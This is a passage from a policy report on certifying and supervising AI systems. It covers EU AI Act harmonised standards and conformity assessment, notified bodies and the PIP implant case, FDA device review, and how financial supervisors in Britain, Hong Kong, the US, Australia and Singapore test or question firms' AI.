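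All of these methods have trouble with differences that nobody recorded. A new manager who cares about safety might introduce both the certificate and the improvements, and the certificate would get the credit. Fines are also an imperfect measure of violations because they depend on where inspectors go. Even so, the Mexican result suggests that a certificate is not reliable evidence of past good conduct, since some firms apply because they are in trouble.

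I would expect the safety result to carry over to AI less well than the others.

A management system can only correct failures that someone detects. An injured worker is hard to overlook, so a firm with a decent management system soon learns that something is wrong, but a payment that the reviewer should have escalated usually goes unnoticed.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has commercial value but, unlike compliance with a harmonised standard, gives its holder no special standing under the EU AI Act. The European Commission asks two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. Experts sent by the national bodies draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Each draft then goes out for public consultation, and the national bodies vote on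 it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of the finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the vendor meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

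Vendors may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance another way, but few are likely to want the extra work and uncertainty. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

The first one, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires vendors of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The presumption therefore covers Article 17 but not accuracy, logging or human oversight, which fall under other articles.

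The other standards are less advanced. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave the stage of each draft on 10 July.

| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Finished, and cited in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | In July, in public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | In July, in public consultation until 30 July |
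| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | In July, in public consultation until 20 August |
| Taxonomy (prEN 18288) | In July, in public consultation until 16 July |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | In July, under revision after consultation, before a new vote |
| Bias (prEN 18283); data quality and governance (prEN 18284) | In July, with the Commission; consultation expected in September |

These standards were due by August 2025 but slipped into 2026, as Adam Leon Smith noted in a newsletter. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026. The drafts on bias and data quality will almost certainly miss it. A consultation usually lasts 12 weeks, so one that began in September would end in late November at the earliest, and the committee would then have to address the comments. The EU has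 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly to allow time to finish the standards.

### Private committees and public questions

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act, unlike the EU's data-protection rules, borrows its method from product-safety law. In that field, committees of engineers have long written standards for boilers and toys. But the AI Act also protects people against discrimination, and critics object that a private committee with many industry members should not decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

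A lender's AI might approve 60% of men and 50% of women. The committee writing a standard on bias could choose a measure of fairness and a permitted gap, or leave both to the vendor. Whoever chooses is settling a question that courts and parliaments argue about, even if the choice is described as technical.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and classed 55% of them as representing companies or consultancies. It then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, the group objected that the standards bodies did not have to disclose who was working on the standards, did not publish minutes and did not balance the interests involved.

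Defenders of standards bodies usually begin with expertise, since few legislators know how to test whether a language model leaks data, and a law that prescribed a test in 2024 would already be out of date. The process also seeks consensus, national bodies vote rather than companies, and anyone can comment on a draft during the consultation. In its reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) added that groups such as the consumer body ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC and the equality network Equinet were taking part, far more than for other product-safety laws. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC says its experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

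These groups can argue in the committee but cannot vote, and companies can more easily afford to take part for years. Public review is also limited. Although ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports around 200 registrations for a single plenary meeting, the committee keeps its ongoing projects confidential, and outsiders see a draft only after the main choices have been made. The October 2025 package narrowed participation further by asking a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

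Readers often have to buy the finished standard as well. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006. In a March 2024 case about toy-safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in giving people access to them.

The Commission's review is the strongest safeguard, because the Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard and, in some circumstances, write its own "common specifications". How well the review works depends on whether the Commission has people who can find a standard's faults. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it had that expertise in-house and what criteria it would apply. On 27 November 2026, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to make the standard-setting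 process more transparent.

The defence is persuasive for methods of measurement. Engineers are the right people to decide how many cases a test needs or how to make a log tamper-evident. But expertise in testing gives them no special authority to decide how many wrongly refused loans a society should tolerate, and adding observers to the committee wouldn't change that. A legislature or supervisor could set those limits and leave the methods to the committee.

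### Pass marks when every policy differs

No standard can contain every bank's escalation threshold, but it could still fix how strictly an organisation must follow whatever rules it has.

Manufacturers have done something similar for decades. ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods, leaves the buyer and seller to define what makes a screw or a syringe faulty and to choose an acceptable quality limit. The standard then gives the sample size and the number of faults at which to reject the batch. For a batch of 2,000 items and a limit of 1%, the normal plan has the inspector check 125 items and reject the batch if four or more are faulty.

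A standard for policy compliance could sort rules by how much harm a breach would cause. For critical rules, such as blocking payments to sanctioned companies, it might require 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 independent cases without a violation. For less serious rules, it might require the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, which takes 299 such cases. Two banks with different escalation thresholds could then pass the same test, each against its own policy.

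The standard would have to specify which cases the rate covers. If one payment in 500 meets the conditions for escalation, a reviewer that never escalates still handles 99.8% of payments correctly. The rate should therefore cover only the cases to which the rule applies. That makes testing harder, because a bank with a million payments a year would have only 2,000 such cases in its logs. The certifier would have to write more test cases or accept a looser limit.

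Rules that call for judgement fit this scheme poorly, because the standard would also need to set a minimum level of agreement between reviewers before anyone counts violations.

A bank could also pass by weakening its policy. Raising the escalation threshold from $1 million to $10 million leaves fewer payments to escalate and fewer chances to fail. Labelling a sanctions rule "less serious" cuts the required sample by nine-tenths. A common pass mark therefore works only if someone with authority over the bank reviews the policy and the labels before the test.

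## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems but no common pass mark for following policy. Before launch, the vendor must show that its system meets these requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists, the vendor carries out this assessment alone.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) merges the old and new texts.

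### What counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as filtering job applications, evaluating students, dispatching ambulances, and pricing life and health insurance for individuals.

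Annex III also includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, but it exempts the detection of financial fraud. The list therefore covers only some of the work of the bank's case reviewer. A system that only decided whether to escalate payments would need no conformity assessment, because that task is not on the list. A system that scores a customer for a car loan needs one, but scoring a company for a loan does not require it.

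A vendor can argue that a listed system is harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk requirements, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, as credit scorers almost always do. Vendors that claim it must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Before the amendment, they also had to summarize their grounds briefly in the database. Now they only have to name the condition they rely on, and authorities must request the reasoning if they want it.

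Vendors have the heaviest duties, and a bank becomes one if it buys a general-purpose model, turns it into a credit scorer and puts it into service under its own name. The bank must then carry out the conformity assessment, and the company that supplied the original system must cooperate. The amendment specifies that cooperation includes providing adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A supplier that fails to cooperate can now be fined.

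Banks' validators have struggled to get much of this from vendors. But a supplier does not have to provide any of it under this rule if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A separate rule requires the vendor of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on information and technical access. That rule has no such exception, and it is unclear how the two rules interact.

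### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| System | Route | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, hiring, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, if the vendor has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The vendor chooses internal control or a notified body | Optional |
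| Other biometric systems in point 1 | Notified body (Annex VII) | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum services |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and certain other regulated products | The product's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product |

The Act describes internal control in less than a page. Under this procedure, the vendor verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after launch match the documentation.

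Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the vendor's quality management system and technical documentation. It can get full access to the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the vendor's tests inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for a use in Annex III, or up to five for a regulated product. It then audits the vendor periodically.

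Vendors normally choose their notified body, but the Act limits shopping around. An applicant must declare that it has not submitted the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. These rules stop a vendor from hiding a refusal, but it can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation.

Vendors of the biometric systems in point 1 can avoid using a notified body only by applying standards that are still unfinished. If the standards are late, all of these systems will need a notified body. The Act excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those that check a customer's face against their passport photo.

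The amendment clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a regulated product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. A manufacturer whose product law allows self-assessment after applying harmonised standards can still choose it, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment also removed machinery from this route. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

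### A bank's credit scorer

Suppose a European bank builds a credit scorer for consumer loans on a purchased language model. The bank is both vendor and deployer.

The bank starts by identifying how the system could harm applicants' health, safety or fundamental rights, and how to reduce those risks. It must check its data for bias, make the system log its activity, and design it so that staff can understand, override and stop it. Before launch, it must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. But each bank picks its own threshold, so one could tolerate wrong refusals in 1% of cases and another in 5%, and each could argue that its figure was appropriate.

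The technical documentation records all of this, including the system's version, design choices, training data, accuracy for particular groups of people, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The bank must keep it available to the authorities for ten years after launch.

Ordinary vendors also need a quality management system with 13 elements, from design control to a list of who is accountable for what. If a bank complies with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law, the Act treats it as having met all but three of these elements: risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a bank could have sound general governance and still have no proper procedure for changing a language model's instructions. The Act partly addresses this gap by requiring that harmonised standards, which now include the one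 on quality management, be taken into account.

The bank then checks its own work under Annex VI and signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, names the signatory and confirms that the bank alone is responsible for it. The bank also adds a digital version of the CE marking found on toys and phone chargers across Europe. If a notified body had taken part, its identification number would follow the marking. A credit scorer's marking has no number, which shows customers that the vendor assessed itself.

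Next, the bank registers the system in the EU database. The entry includes the system's purpose, a basic description of how it works, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration, but not the test results.

Before first use, the bank must also assess how the scorer could affect people's fundamental rights. Most private firms are exempt, but those that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance are not. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The bank sends the results to the authority in a standard form.

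None of these steps requires anyone to check the scorer against the bank's own lending policy. For example, the policy might require the bank to refer every applicant with an incomplete income record to a loan officer. A careful bank would make compliance with that rule one of its test metrics, but a bank could leave the rule out and still declare conformity with the Act.

### After launch

The national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for a bank's credit-scoring system. It can demand full access to the system's documentation and its training and testing data. It can also get the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A supervisor in the euro area's joint system of bank supervision should also pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

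The bank must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically hurt. A scorer that illegally discriminates against women would therefore qualify, but the bank would have to notice the discrimination to report it. The bank must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Financial rules may require longer, but six months could be too short for an applicant who learns a year later that others with similar finances got a loan.

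An AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to its purpose or a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects compliance with the requirements. Replacing the underlying model would often qualify, while changing one sentence of the instructions might or might not.

Under internal control, the bank itself decides whether a change to the system requires a new assessment. Under Annex VII, the notified body decides, and the vendor has to tell it about any change that could affect compliance. For a system that changes every month, this difference could matter more than the examination before launch.

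If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the vendor described in advance in its documentation do not count as substantial modifications. This makes sense for a narrow, tested range of changes, but a vague description of future "improvements" would make the original assessment almost meaningless. Under internal control, nobody outside the company has to approve the wording.

### The new dates

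The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The two main reasons the European Parliament and Council gave were that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities. Without them, vendors would have had to comply with general requirements that nobody had translated into tests, and some would have needed certificates from bodies that did not exist.

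The postponement also enlarges an exemption. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its credit scorer in November 2027 could therefore avoid the conformity assessment as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, but it would need the assessment if it launched the same scorer a month later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

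The exemption may not last long for a language model, because vendors retire old models. It could also give banks a reason to keep an outdated model running.

### How notified bodies get designated

An organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to its country's notifying authority. The organisation must be independent of the vendors it assesses and of their competitors, may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement, and needs competent permanent staff and liability insurance. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to the designation if the organisation has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it doesn't.

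The amendment adds a list of codes that define what each notified body is competent to assess. Some refer to product laws, three cover types of biometric system, and eight cover technologies, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A notified body could therefore be qualified to assess image analysis in medical devices but not a language model that advises doctors. This is a sensible response to the shortage of people who know both AI and a particular industry, but a code only helps if the authority tests whether the body has the competence it describes.

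Organisations that are already notified bodies under product law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can use their existing documents, and can make a single application where the product law provides for one. In the meantime, they may assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law if an authority has already checked their independence and competence.

The amendment's preamble describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for regulated products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying for designation. If the 18-month limit applies, a medical-device body still waiting for its AI designation in August 2028 could not assess the systems that need assessment.

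### The AI Office's part

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The amendment makes it the only supervisor of many systems built on them, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, order a company to explain its system, appoint outside auditors and impose fines. To force a company to cooperate, it can charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

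Systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their financial services are an exception, so a bank that builds its own credit scorer answers to its financial supervisor. Supervision is more awkward if an AI company sells banks a ready-made scorer based on its own model. The AI Office would then supervise the AI company and the national supervisor would supervise the bank that uses the scorer, so neither authority would oversee both companies if the scorer broke the rules.

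When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that too. In practice these will mostly be biometric systems, because the other Annex III uses are assessed through internal control, and the AI Office's power over companies that build both model and system doesn't cover regulated products. An example might be an emotion-recognition system that a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

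The vendor applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The vendor still pays the notified body directly. Unlike in the ordinary route, the vendor apparently doesn't pick its examiner, a change that the Gujarat experiment suggests is valuable. But the amendment doesn't require the experiment's random draw, fixed fee or repeat checks.

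### How many authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules after launch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs an online guide to the Act, counted the appointments on 17 June 2026.

| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated | 9 |
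| One designated, or a proposal or announcement made | 12 |
| None designated | 6 |

More than ten months after the deadline, two-thirds of the EU's 27 members had not finished. Italy, Ireland and Denmark were among those that had. Germany, where TÜV Rheinland and several other large certification companies are based, had a bill that still needed to pass both chambers of parliament. More countries may have finished since, because several others also had bills under way.

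Notified bodies are further behind. Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device notified bodies, expected that the procedures for designating them under the AI Act might not be able to start until early 2027, which would leave none designated in late 2026. Team-NB's members have an interest in longer deadlines, but the shortage of notifying authorities supports their forecast.

### The PIP breast implants

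Medical devices provide the best evidence of what notified bodies can do, because Europe has relied on these bodies to certify risky devices since the 1990s. Their best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which for years filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Roughly 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

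TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP had hired, approved PIP's quality system. It announced all eight of its visits to the manufacturer between 1998 and 2008. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

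TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that the rules had not required it to test implants. A German patient who had her implants removed in 2012 sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. The patient lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice that year, but in a different PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

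A French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court ordered a new hearing in 2018. In May 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent. A certifier that discounts future losses by 10% a year would count a loss 11 years away at about a third of its size.

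PIP's methods would work on an AI assessor too. A vendor that knows the audit date can switch on a stricter filter the day before, which is much easier than hiding barrels of silicone, as PIP did. An assessor who reads only the vendor's test reports is as easy to deceive as EY was in the Wirecard case.

### Stricter rules and the shortage that followed

The EU replaced its medical-device rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now audit each relevant manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. They also test samples of devices. Experts from the Commission and other member states help vet the notified bodies, which makes it harder for one lenient country to approve a weak body.

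Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and access to the vendor's premises but, unlike the medical-device rules, doesn't require unannounced visits. Vendors of medical devices that contain AI will still get unannounced visits under the medical-device rules, but vendors of face-recognition systems might not get them unless their notified body chooses to make them.

Stricter rules for certifiers also reduced their number. Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012, but only 36 had qualified under the new regulation by late 2022. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under that regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire in 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by May of that year.

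Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if manufacturers met certain conditions. As a result, many devices certified under the system that had missed PIP's fraud could stay on the market for several more years.

These deadlines now overlap with those of the AI Act. In 2027 and 2028, medical-device bodies will be finishing the backlog of old devices while they apply for AI designation and assess the first AI devices under the new requirements. Team-NB warns of bottlenecks and says the late standards will make each assessment more complex. It considers the one-year postponement too short because nearly two years had already passed largely unused.

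### Should most uses stay under internal control?

The Commission can move the other Annex III uses, including credit scoring, to the notified-body route without a new law, although the Parliament or the Council can object. Article 43 requires the Commission to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The limited capacity of certification bodies is the best argument for leaving things as they are. Suppose 5,000 systems in Annex III needed certificates at the same time. From the first designation in January 2019 to October 2022, the medical-device bodies issued about 530 certificates a year under the new regulation. At that pace, 5,000 certificates would take more than nine years, or about a year and a half at the faster pace the bodies forecast for the following 19 months. The comparison is rough, but even the faster pace leaves little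 room for reassessing systems after every major change.

Internal control also assigns the assessment to the vendor, which holds most of the evidence, and the declaration of conformity leaves the vendor solely responsible. Until the standards exist, a notified body would add little, because it would largely be replacing the vendor's judgement with its own. The PIP breast implant case also shows that an outside certificate can create confidence even when little checking was done.

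The vendor decides whether its system is high-risk, what error rate is acceptable, whether the system passed, and whether a later change requires a new assessment. Most breaches by vendors carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so under the deterrence condition a false declaration is profitable mainly when exposure is unlikely. Exposure is probably unlikely for many Annex III uses. A patient with a ruptured implant eventually sees a doctor, but an applicant wrongly refused by a credit-scoring system gets a letter that looks like any other refusal.

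The Act's division of labour looks odd because it can require an outside assessor for products, whose failures are often visible, but generally doesn't for decisions about loans, jobs and exam results, whose errors are hard for the affected person to notice. The division follows existing product law, which already had notified bodies for devices and lifts but none for lending or hiring.

The case for internal control therefore seems stronger for banks than for employers. A bank has a supervisor that knows its business, can demand its documentation and receives its assessment of the effects on applicants. If that supervisor checks even a small sample of declarations thoroughly, banks have a reason to sign them carefully. Few employers have a comparable authority already examining how they hire. If notified bodies gain capacity, it would be better to use it on hiring systems before credit scoring.

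The Commission will have little evidence for this decision for some time. Vendors do not have to complete the first compulsory assessments until December 2027. Their declarations will not show how many systems should have failed, so somebody would have to re-examine a random sample of those that passed to estimate the number.

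## Testing by supervisors

A supervisor could re-examine such a sample itself. It has legal power over the bank and doesn't depend on the bank for business. Few financial supervisors have tested an AI system this way, though, and most have asked firms to describe their controls instead.

### Four ways to check a bank's AI

| What the supervisor does | For the payment reviewer | What this yields | What it can miss |
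|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the bank's controls | Reads approval records, test reports and incident logs, and interviews staff | A judgement on whether the bank manages the system sensibly | Wrong decisions that the bank's own checks missed |
| Observes the bank's tests | Discusses the test plan with the bank and follows the results | Knowledge of how the bank tested and what it found | Cases that the bank left out |
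| Runs its own tests | Puts its own cases through the system and scores the decisions | A violation rate for those cases | Failures on other kinds of case, and later changes |
| Approves the system before use | Compares the evidence with legal requirements and permits or refuses the launch | A formal decision that the bank may use the system | Behaviour after the launch |

Only approval produces anything like a certificate. If examiners look at the bank's controls and raise no objection, that doesn't mean the payment reviewer has passed a test, because the examiners may never have looked at it. If the bank has 100 AI systems and examiners pick five at random, there is a 95% chance that they leave out the payment reviewer. Examiners who do look at it usually judge whether the bank's procedures are reasonable, and they can object to the same procedures next year. American banks also generally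 aren't allowed to disclose what examiners tell them, so customers can't rely on a clean examination.

### Live trials in Britain and Hong Kong

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, runs a programme called AI Live Testing. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) describes it as a service for firms with mature prototypes they intend to launch soon. The first group joined in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026, according to the FCA (2026). Their systems include AI agents that make payments and tools that detect money laundering or give consumers credit-score information. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials involve real customers in a controlled live market.

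The firms test their own systems. FCA staff and a technical partner, the London company Advai, help them work out how to evaluate the AI, manage its risks and monitor it after launch. The FCA mostly observes, and firms that finish the programme don't receive a certificate. The FCA sees how about 15 firms approach similar problems, so it learns things that no single bank could. It plans to publish a report on good and poor practice.

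The programme has produced little evidence to judge it by so far. The second group should finish by the end of the year, and the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), the regulator's reply to comments on its proposal, schedules the evaluation report for the first quarter of 2027. The firms volunteered, probably with systems they were fairly confident about, so even good results would be weak evidence about the systems that firms kept back.

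The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's bank supervisor, has a similar sandbox for generative AI, which it runs with the state-owned technology park Cyberport. It chose 15 uses from 10 banks for the first round in December 2024, and 27 uses from 20 banks for the second in October 2025. The second round puts more weight on safety, including the use of one AI system to check another. Here too, the banks and their technology partners do the testing, and the supervisor gives feedback.

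### What American insurance commissioners ask

State commissioners supervise insurers in the US. Twelve states have been trying out a set of AI questionnaires since March 2026. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), contains the August draft. Most of the states each chose one to ten insurers. Some sent the questions as part of a formal examination, and others used them as a survey (NAIC, 2026).

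In the first questionnaire, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each area of its business, from marketing to claims. Regulators can stop there if the insurer uses little AI. The second questionnaire covers governance, the third covers individual high-risk models, and the fourth covers the kinds of data the models use. For a high-risk model, the insurer has to report the model's version and limitations, when it was last tested, how it was validated, and any action a regulator has taken concerning it.

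None of the four questionnaires requires the regulator to run the model, although the answers can lead to a deeper examination. The insurer also sets the criteria for "high-risk", so an insurer that rates its claims model as moderate could leave it out of the third questionnaire. A regulator can guard against this by asking for the full inventory with the insurer's risk ratings, which the August draft now explicitly requests.

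The published lessons were modest ones: some questions and definitions needed clarification, and insurers varied widely in their use of AI. The commissioners planned to consider a final version at their autumn meeting. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, had described a similarly modest purpose in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025), saying that regulators want to understand what companies are doing and which controls they have.

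### Australia's review and Singapore's guidelines

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has published more critical findings. In late 2025 it examined AI at a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds, and in April 2026 it wrote to the whole industry about the weaknesses. According to APRA (2026), boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. Some firms depended on a single provider for several uses of AI, and APRA saw little evidence of contracts that covered audit rights or model updates. Many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI, so they often checked systems after they were in use.

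APRA also found that firms relied on samples and one-off checks, which it considers ill suited to models that change and degrade over time. This goes too far as a criticism of sampling itself. A random sample of 2,995 logged decisions is as good a test of an AI system's past month as it would be of a team of clerks'. It is a much weaker guide to the next month, so the bank has to repeat the sampling. APRA found that few firms monitored their systems continuously.

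The letter gives no numbers and names no firms, so a reader can't tell whether "few" means two firms or ten. But APRA does say it will consider enforcement against firms that fail to control their AI risks, and that warning may have more effect than the findings.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026, following a 2024 review of AI at major banks. The guidelines cover all AI, including generative AI and agents, so Singapore's examiners will have criteria for the kind of system that American model-risk guidance leaves out. The requirements on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027 and those on controls over a system's life cycle from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Firms are also accountable for AI that other companies build or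 run for them (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)).

Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 about AI agents. MAS's guidelines aren't law, and breaching one is not in itself an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it judges how risky a firm is.

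### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more experience with AI than any bank supervisor, and it can keep a product off the market. By mid-2025 it had publicly listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans.

Nearly all of these devices took a route called 510(k). The company identifies a similar device already on the market and submits evidence that its own is about as safe and effective. FDA reviewers study the evidence, ask for more if they need it, and clear or refuse the device. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take a different route, called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. On every route, the reviewers mainly judge tests that the company ran or paid for, and they don't normally run the software on a secret set of scans.

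The evidence can be very good. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs and indicates whether clinic staff should refer the patient to a specialist. The referral decision is similar to the payment reviewer's choice to escalate. Its maker had tested the software on 900 patients at 10 ordinary clinics, where it detected the disease in about 87% of the patients who had it and cleared about 90% of those who didn't.

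Most devices had weaker support. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues reviewed the public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126, the company had tested the software only on existing data, and for 93 the summary mentioned no test at more than one site. The researchers also trained models at one hospital to spot collapsed lungs, and the models did worse at other hospitals. The FDA may have seen tests that the summaries omit, but a hospital that buys a device has only the summary.

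*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that some of the faults were already present when the FDA authorised the devices. A recall can be as simple as a software correction, though, and recalls affecting 6% of devices aren't alarming by themselves.

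Under FDA rules, a company that suggests a 510(k) clearance is an official approval has misbranded the device.

### Changes approved in advance

A device that needed a new review for every update would soon be out of date. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the agency finished its guidance on such plans for AI two years later.

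In a plan, the company describes the changes it wants to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of the eye software might ask to retrain it for a new brand of camera. The plan would state where the new photographs will come from, the minimum share of diseased eyes that the retrained version must catch, and what happens if it catches fewer. If the new version meets the targets, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

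FDA review is much stronger than internal control under the EU AI Act because the FDA's reviewers can reject a vague plan for future changes. Under internal control, no outsider has to approve the vendor's description of those changes.

A bank supervisor could approve a similar plan for the payment reviewer. Under the plan, the bank might be allowed to adopt the next version of its vendor's model if that version commits no sanctions violations in 2,995 fresh cases and escalates at least as reliably as the old one. Otherwise the bank would keep the old version, if the vendor still offers it. Because the bank would be running the test that decides whether it may proceed, the supervisor would have to repeat some of these tests.

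FDA review covers the product, but nobody at the agency checks how each hospital sets it up. Setup matters even more for a bank's language model. For example, according to the NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told insurance commissioners in August that models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when they got ten times as much computing budget, without retraining.

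### Volkswagen and the move to the road

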